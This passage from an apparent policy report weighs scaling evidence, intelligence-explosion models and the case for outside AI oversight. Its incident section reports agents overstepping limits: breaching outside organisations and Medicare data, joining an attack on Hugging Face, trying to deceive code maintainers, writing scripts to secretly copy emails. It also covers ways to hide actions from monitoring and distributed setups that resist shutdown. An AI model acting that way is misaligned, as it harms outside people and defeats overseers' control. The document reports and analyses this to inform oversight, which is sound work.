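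The company is a less useful answer when agents from many owners work together. Each owner might follow the rules for its own agents while the agents together did something no owner had planned. A regulator would then need rules for the places where agents meet, such as the marketplaces that Tomašev and colleagues envisage, with conditions for entry and someone who can halt trading. If the agents met on an improvised message board, as they did in July, the regulator would have no operator to address.

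Whether copies count as one system also matters if a rule applies only to systems above a certain size. Ten groups of 18,000 copies might each fall below the limit, while all 180,000 together exceeded it. If the regulator counted only copies that worked towards a common goal, it would have to know what they were doing, which could change within hours. Counting all the copies under one owner would be easier, but it would treat a chatbot service with a million separate conversations the same as a million agents working on one project.

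## Whether more compute leads to superintelligence

Linking data centres gives a developer more compute. The third premise of the case for oversight is that enough compute would produce abilities beyond human ones. The usual argument for this premise has four steps. First, a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. Second, lower error brings broader ability. Third, ability doesn't stop at the human level. Fourth, AI systems that do AI research speed up all of this. The evidence is strong for the first step and weakens with each later one.

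### Prediction error falls as compute grows

A model's loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls along a power law as training compute grows. A common way to write such a law is:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the error term, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. With α = 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error term by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase cuts what remains by the same percentage. Halving the error term would need 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that training compute has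 grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes nine or ten years.

The exponent depends on how researchers fit the curve. OpenAI's figure of about 0.05 came from a fit without a separate floor. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study included a floor, and its results imply an exponent near 0.15, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error above the floor by about 30 percent. With either exponent, returns diminish steeply, because each further reduction by the same percentage takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

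A small fall in loss can still matter, because loss is an average over all tokens and most of them are either easy or unpredictable. Suppose one token in 100 requires reasoning, such as the result at the end of a calculation. If the model's probability for the right token rises from 10 to 50 percent on those tokens and doesn't change on the rest, the loss on those tokens falls by 1.6, but the average falls by only 0.016. For a model with an average loss of 2, that is a fall of less than 1 percent, even though the model now gets the calculation right half the time instead of one time in ten.

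A forum post, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, makes a similar point about whole tasks. If most very smart people have less than a 5 percent chance of completing a task, a mind with a 50 percent chance has a huge advantage. But the same mind may have less than a 1 percent chance on slightly harder tasks. So a modest gain in ability makes some new problems feasible, while many others remain too hard.

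Larger training runs also need more data. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run with a hundred times the compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, but its design for a ten-gigawatt run assumed 2,000 trillion. Developers would have to fill the gap by repeating text, using images and video, or training on other models' output.

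Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data. They also cite a study by Ho and others, which found that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. If Millidge is right, progress depends on a continuing supply of good data. Filtering pre-training text probably gives a one-time gain, but developers can produce more practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI systems could help design them.

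### From lower error to broader ability

Users care about a model's abilities rather than its loss. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the scores of many tests into one scale, so ability can be compared with compute. From Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more ECI points. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the relationship is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. This supports the second step, but it also means that ability, like loss, improves by equal amounts only when compute is multiplied.

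The best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By the same conversion, the last 17 points, gained in little more than a year, correspond to about 14 times the compute. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about three. This matches one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so the match may be a coincidence.

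A model's abilities can depend heavily on things other than the size of its training run. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released half a year earlier, although Epoch AI says it probably used less training compute. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning and into letting the model think before it answers. The argument that more compute leads to superintelligence therefore has to include compute for reinforcement learning and inference, and allow for better algorithms.

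The philosopher Toby Ord objects that inference is an expensive way to gain ability. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, but it pays for inference on every question. If each equal gain in accuracy takes ten times as many tokens, three gains raise the cost of a task from $1 to $1,000. If each task took a hundred times as much thinking, the 180,000 copies that the example cluster could run would complete only as many tasks as 1,800 copies do now. A company might then show an impressive answer long before it could run a "country of geniuses". Cheaper tokens weaken the objection, as does training the next model on the results of long thinking, which makes some of that thinking unnecessary.

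Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He argues that text captures only a small part of the world, and that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through their eyes as the largest models are trained on. A system that predicts tokens may learn how people describe a falling cup without learning to predict what will happen to the cup. If so, more compute would keep lowering the loss on text without closing this gap. But LeCun's objection is to the method, and the systems he prefers, which learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, would also train on accelerators.

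The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees unreliability as the main fault. Models do well on average but fail unpredictably on cases that differ from their training data, which average scores don't show. This matters most in long tasks. If an agent got one step in 1,000 wrong and ten times the compute reduced its mistakes by 11 percent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps would rise only from 37 to 41 percent.

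In practice, reliability has improved much faster than that. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) summarises a paper by 22 researchers, which reports that the best systems could handle only tasks of a few seconds in 2023 and now complete tasks that take an expert hours or days. The paper also reports that models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, so Marcus's complaint has not been resolved.

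Progress on two tests that models used to fail is also evidence against the sceptics' view. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI published it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best score rose from 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026 to 30 percent in July, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 62.7 percent in September, with GPT-6 Astra.

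On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with different software around it, including OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point gain came from the software, since the model was the same. The scores are also weak evidence of how well the model does work whose results nobody can check quickly. But anyone who cited these two tests in early 2026 as examples of what language models cannot do would have been wrong within months.

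### Ability beyond the human level

A model trained on human text may not level off near the ability of the best people who wrote it, for two reasons. First, predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist writes down a measurement after making it, whereas a model that gives that number a high probability before reading it must already know something that the scientist had to learn from the experiment. Second, reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes a check, whether or not a person could have thought of it. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves became better than any human player.

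Outside games, results in 2026 are uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newest models generally beat people at optimisation problems that the people spent 8 to 40 hours on, but solve few complex debugging problems. They distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a program faster, from the broad abilities that most of the economy uses. Narrow abilities could improve rapidly in mathematics and software, where checking an answer takes little time or effort, while broad ones improve slowly for lack of suitable data. The resulting system would greatly outperform people at some intellectual work, but it would not be a superintelligence, which has to do so at practically all of it. Narrow progress may eventually improve broad abilities too, for instance if an AI system working to raise a test score finds a way for models to learn from very few examples.

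François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain achieves what it does because it has a body, a language, schools, tools and the accumulated knowledge of others. Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't accomplish anything exceptional, because circumstances limit them more than their brains do. A better brain in the same circumstances would soon run into the same limits, so Chollet did not expect an explosion of intelligence inside a single machine.

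Chollet's argument works well against the idea of an isolated machine that thinks its way to omnipotence, but it is a less convincing reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. An AI system can also have the library, the instruments and the tools, and linked data centres would give it a million other systems to work with. The part of his argument that still holds is close to Amodei's own caveat that cells grow at their own pace and physicists lack data. In some fields, such limits determine the speed of progress whether humans or AI systems do the research.

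The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get much out of electric motors because they first had to change their layouts. The figures so far fit this view. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

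Slow adoption limits how much a capable system changes the world, but it does not show that the system lacks the ability. It matters least inside the AI companies, which can use a new model on the day they finish training it. The fourth step of the argument concerns that kind of use.

### AI systems that do AI research

The idea of a machine that designs better machines goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. It got its most prominent backing so far in September 2026, when Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that the process could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal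 capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

Their argument is that only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models, while a single developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level in this work. These systems would help build better successors, and the same hardware could run more copies of them. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

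Chan and colleagues say preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also think a shortage of hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Exame reports that, according to the paper, the explosion has not begun but the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

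Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried to calculate where that turning point lies. Almost any technology helps to improve itself a little, so they ask when the help is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if the developer adds no more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

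The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so this ratio is about 1. The third factor is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or 15 points for a tenfold gain. The product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

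For example, a 10 percent gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI by about 0.6 points. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, the better model adds nearly 10 percent, which in time yields another 10 percent gain in efficiency, and the loop continues. If each point adds only 9 percent, later gains shrink to about 5 percent and then about 3 percent, and the effect fades.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still close to zero. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

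The estimate could be too high or too low. The fourfold gain comes from employees' reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey of technical workers, the gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. But the 9 percent figure is an average since early 2025 and is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The economists therefore don't rule out the loop becoming self-sustaining soon.

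Even then, it might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half of training costs, and AI systems make one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If chips run at 50 percent of their theoretical maximum speed, better programs can at most double their speed.

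### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and this takes compute. A common objection to the fourth step is that experiments limit research more than thinking time does, so that a million additional researchers would mostly wait for chips. Whether they would depends on how easily extra research effort can replace experimental compute. Economists call this quantity the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put it into a standard formula:

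effective research = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, both start at 1, and the amount of compute stays fixed. With σ = 2, twenty times the labour produces about 7.5 times the effective research, and adding labour can keep increasing it without limit. With σ = 0.5, twenty times the labour produces only 1.9 times as much, and no amount of labour can raise it above twice its starting level.

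The figure of twenty is based on Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which says that the cognitive labour AI models can supply grows more than twentyfold every year. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely. If σ for AI research is well below 1, most of that labour would add little to the research as long as experimental compute stayed the same.

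To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a falling share of their costs, which suggests that they could replace people with compute fairly easily. They estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, a software-only explosion, with no new chips, is at least possible.

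The second version of the calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. If ideas have to be tested on models nearly as large as the best ones, experiments get more expensive as those models grow, even while each operation gets cheaper. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests they had no alternative. The estimate of how easily extra thinking can replace experiments was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero means it cannot replace them at all. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

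The data don't show which of the two versions is right, as there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the proportion changed. Epoch AI later estimated a very different proportion, with only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going into final training runs and most of the rest into experiments. Assuming the wrong proportion wouldn't affect the result if the true one was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

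Tom Davidson of Forethought, who has argued since 2025 that limited compute would probably not stop an intelligence explosion early on, doubts the low values for a different reason. The low values imply that an unlimited number of brilliant, very fast researchers could barely speed up progress with today's chips. He argues that such researchers could choose their experiments better, run them on smaller models and stop the hopeless ones early. This is plausible up to a point, but some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, and researchers can find that out only through a large run.

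Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem, that some algorithmic improvements may pay off only on bigger training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would add nothing until the developer had the compute to use it. By one study's estimate, algorithms for pre-training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This gap may also have a more harmless cause, because researchers who expect their compute to keep growing have little reason to look for algorithms that work best when compute stays fixed.

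They propose settling the matter by experiment. A company could randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No company has published such figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model from October 2026, leaves out both kinds of compute bottleneck and studies only how far AI labour can replace human labour. In that model, too, tasks that only people can do slow progress on the rest until AI systems learn to do them.

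Linked data centres matter less if thinking can replace experiments, because a company could then greatly speed up its research with the hardware it already has, and limits on new clusters would come too late. If thinking cannot replace them, faster progress requires building more compute, and large sites remain the place where progress can be slowed.

Training time is a separate constraint. Training a large model takes three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every round of improvement needed a new model, at most four rounds would fit into a year, however clever the researchers were. For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds have to get shorter. If the first took three months and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into six months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord finds that such runaway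 growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. This could still be much too fast for a government that needs two years to pass a law.

### What the companies' own progress shows

Anthropic has a formal threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when AI abilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and research automation is a plausible cause. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. In early November, it wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

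METR published an investigation of the same question on 5 November, after its staff had spent months with unusually deep access to Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the unredacted report. She concludes from the investigation that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

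The argument depends mostly on that condition. If coding agents double a company's speed once and then run short of experiments, the company settles at a faster but steady pace. That is a much smaller change than self-sustaining acceleration, in which the first doubling helps bring about the second. Evidence that Anthropic now works twice as fast would support the fourth step, but it would not yet show that the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration.

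Public scores did not show the rate of improvement doubling again by September. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, well before AI systems did much of the research. It has since climbed by around 15 points a year, including between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index would not show a very recent change, because companies use their newest models internally before they release them.

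A public contest tests AI systems as researchers more directly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent of speed-up, mainly because most of their ideas failed. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. However, the current record is already highly optimised, so further gains are hard for anyone.

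*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence is what companies choose to publish. The METR investigation provides evidence beyond this, but outsiders can read only the redacted version.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts range from months to decades, partly because they predict different events. Cunningham and colleagues quote Clark's prediction and a 2025 study of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* gives the result of a large 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the slowest current forecast,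 from its expert panel.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028, by "tentative" extrapolation |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor autonomously | 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, grows three times as fast | By 2029: 20 percent (experts), 8 percent (superforecasters) |
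| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | AI automates most research, and technology advances over ten times faster within five years | 53 percent of them saw at least an even chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Some of these events could happen without the others. An AI system might build its own successor in 2028 and still be poor at legal work, which would prove Clark right without contradicting the panel. The panel's definition is also demanding, since the date would be delayed if people stayed ahead in even one occupation. The forecasts from 2023 and 2025 predate the rapid automation that Anthropic reported in 2026.

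Chan and colleagues also cite models of what would follow full automation. In some of them, progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), the year and a half begins only when AI systems do all of the research. OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028. If it met the target and the models were right, progress would be ten times faster by the autumn of 2029.

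## Why outside oversight is said to be needed, and the case against

Even if enough compute does produce superhuman abilities, governments need to step in only if developers' own controls fall short. Supporters of outside oversight expect those controls to fall short. Their reasons concern who bears the risk, how competition affects a cautious company, how well developers have contained their systems so far, whether anyone could stop a system spread over many sites, and how much power its owner would have.

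### People outside the companies bear the risk

A company that builds a more capable model collects the revenue, while other people may suffer much of the damage if something goes wrong. Suppose the company can earn an extra $1 billion by finishing a model a month early, but rushing adds a 1 percent chance of $300 billion in damage to others. The expected damage is $3 billion, three times the gain, yet the company still profits unless it has to pay for the damage.

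Courts can make companies pay for damage they cause through carelessness, and Amodei wants this to continue alongside any new AI law, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In September, he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). This is one executive's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, victims might recover only part of their losses, because a company can't pay more than it has.

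A smaller case has already occurred in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model under test gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learnt of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records.

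Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed data on other Australian government websites, at least five in all. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email. Australians had no say in the test and relied on the company to tell them it had gone wrong.

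The security company Manifold has collected 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The collection can't include incidents that companies did not disclose or never noticed.

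Isabelle Freiling, who studies science and technology communication at the University of Utah, compares AI to oil in KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*, saying nobody would let Exxon decide how to regulate oil. She thinks rules need broad public debate to be legitimate, because AI affects different groups differently. Görgen (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* about the September White House accord, which leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. He adds that governments of the Global South can only watch.

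Some people who want a public say in AI would start with its present effects rather than superintelligence. People already live with AI surveillance and nearby data centres, and a regulator with a small staff can't deal with every problem at once. The Utah Civic Compact, a campaign group, wants limits on automated licence plate readers and data centres. Its spokesman Clark Dice also worries that people who leave their thinking to AI will lose the ability to do it themselves.

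Some rules would serve both purposes. A duty to report incidents quickly would have helped Medicare's operator this year and could give early warning of something worse. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome such a duty. But a limit on the size of training runs would do nothing about licence plate readers, so regulators do have to choose when they consider measures like that.

### Competition punishes a company that slows down alone

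Suppose two equally advanced companies would both prefer a slower race. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the other, so each does better by maintaining its pace, whatever the other does. Both end up in the fast race that neither wanted. A rule that binds both would solve the problem.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This roughly fits the argument for outside oversight, because a company with a small lead has the most to lose from stopping.

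But companies have sometimes slowed down anyway. Anthropic temporarily halted training after the summer's incidents, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and using teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments.

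On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic says this latest delay did not follow an incident. It wants to protect the weights better and improve alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News notes that small-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving over a hundred more.

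Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, it would take up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the American lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

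Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The essay announcing the delay also described how Claude had sped up the writing of Anthropic's in-house software, which may have impressed investors more than the delay worried them. A better test will be whether customers leave for a rival's newer model.

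Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that competition can drive companies to cut corners, but argues that it can also reward caution. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example also induces others to race. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

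A national law has the same weakness as a single company's restraint, because it binds only that country's developers. The objection is that China will catch up if America slows down. Amodei takes this seriously enough to call a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A six-month pause could use up America's whole lead if the lower end of his estimate is right.

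The objection is weaker against some kinds of restraint than others. A rival who steals a model's weights gets the result of months of training in one file, so time spent protecting the weights also protects the lead. Governments can also slow a rival by limiting chip sales to it. The former senator Mitt Romney complained in November that America had used competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI while selling China the chips it would need to get ahead. Joint limits would avoid the problem altogether, but only if each country could check what the other was doing. President Trump said in November that he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China, KSL reports, but he did not specify them.

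### Developers have failed to contain their own systems

The incidents of 2026 are the main evidence that companies can't yet be relied on to control their agents. The table lists six of these incidents and shows whether cooperation among many agents mattered in each.

| Incident | Scale | One agent or many? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, April to July | Three organisations breached in six runs | One agent in each run |
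| Australian government websites, disclosed in September | At least five sites | No sign that it took a group |
| Hugging Face, July | About 700 agents joined the attack | Many |
| UK government test, July | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | Mostly one, though some agents used what others had left behind |
| OpenAI research model, September | Limited internet access | One model; no sign that it took a group |
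| OpenAI agent, disclosed in November | Wrote scripts to copy emails secretly but never ran them | One |

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 earlier test runs and found three incidents of its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told during hacking exercises that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. The most serious breach exposed several hundred rows of an organisation's real data, and in another, a model's harmful code ran on 15 outside computers. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

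The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest carried on, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic concludes that the cause was closer to an operational failure than to bad intentions in the models, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases.

In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an *Incident Report* on 122 of its own test runs. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, most of them taken by one agent over several days. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people who could approve it, but a human maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI stopped all the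 runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

Most of these incidents are indirect evidence about linked data centres, because they could have happened on a small part of one data centre. Only the Hugging Face attack clearly depended on scale. But rare failures become frequent when a company runs enough copies. Anthropic's six runs amount to a failure rate of about one in 23,500. If each of the 180,000 copies on the example cluster did one such task and failed at that rate, about eight would break into real systems. The rate may be much lower in ordinary work than in hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, though it was one in 12 in AISI's test, which allowed open internet access.

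Scale also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. According to Information Age, OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, using around 7,000 processors, which costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations so far. In September, both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

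The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In these six incidents, people failed to direct or constrain the agents but could still stop them once they noticed. Noticing was harder, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

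The stronger objection is that AISI's tests were unusually permissive. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It also misconfigured some tasks, which led an agent to treat them as impossible to complete within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in some correctly configured runs. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's findings, since AISI sells no models and was embarrassed by its own report.

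AISI's incident also supports the broader objection that regulators know less than developers and would do no better. AISI is a government body with skilled staff, yet it made the same sort of mistake as the companies. Politicians may do worse. In November, the US homeland security secretary relayed a suggestion that superintelligence might be behind outages at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the aviation authority, though he also said he was almost certain they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, such as a router installation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

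But outsiders can find problems a developer has missed even if they know less than it does overall. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. They were able to do the review because OpenAI gave them access. A regulator could demand the same access from an unwilling company and hire people who know how to use it.

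### A system spread over many sites is harder to stop

Shutdownability is the ability to stop a model's training and its running copies if the model turns out to be misaligned or people misuse it. Kryś and colleagues warn that training methods which work across distant sites could weaken it.

The number of sites a stop order has to reach depends on how they divide the work. In a pipeline, closing any one site halts the run until engineers reassign its layers. With data parallelism or DiLoCo, each site has the whole model, so the others can continue if the software allows it. Decoupled DiLoCo does, because Google designed it to keep training through hardware failures, and it handles a site closed by a regulator the same way as one that has lost power.

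Suppose eight equal sites are halfway through a 100-day run when a government closes one of them. If speed depends only on computing power, the other seven finish the remaining 50 days' work in about 57 days, so the closure delays the model by about a week. Closing four sites would delay it by 50 days. To stop the run, an order has to reach all eight sites or the coordinator that combines their results. Even without the coordinator, each site has a copy of the weights, which the owner could use to resume training elsewhere later.

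The number of sites doesn't matter much if one law-abiding company owns them all, because a regulator can give the company a single order and punish it for disobeying. The number becomes a problem if the owner refuses, if the sites are in countries that disagree about the order, or if agents have gained control of some of the machines.

Running copies are harder to stop than a training run because they don't depend on one another. Closing one of eight equal sites removes an eighth of the copies, and the remaining copies can take over the unfinished tasks using a few hundred kilobytes of text per task. The July attack did not recover after losing its main coordinators, but all its agents ran at a single company that could shut them down together.

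Decentralised projects could leave regulators with no company to address and no coordinator to shut down. Kryś and colleagues explain that in a true peer-to-peer network, the participants' computers coordinate directly, check each other's work and replace any machine that drops out. Developers of decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. Publishing a model's weights removes less control, because anyone who wants to run very many copies still needs specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres.

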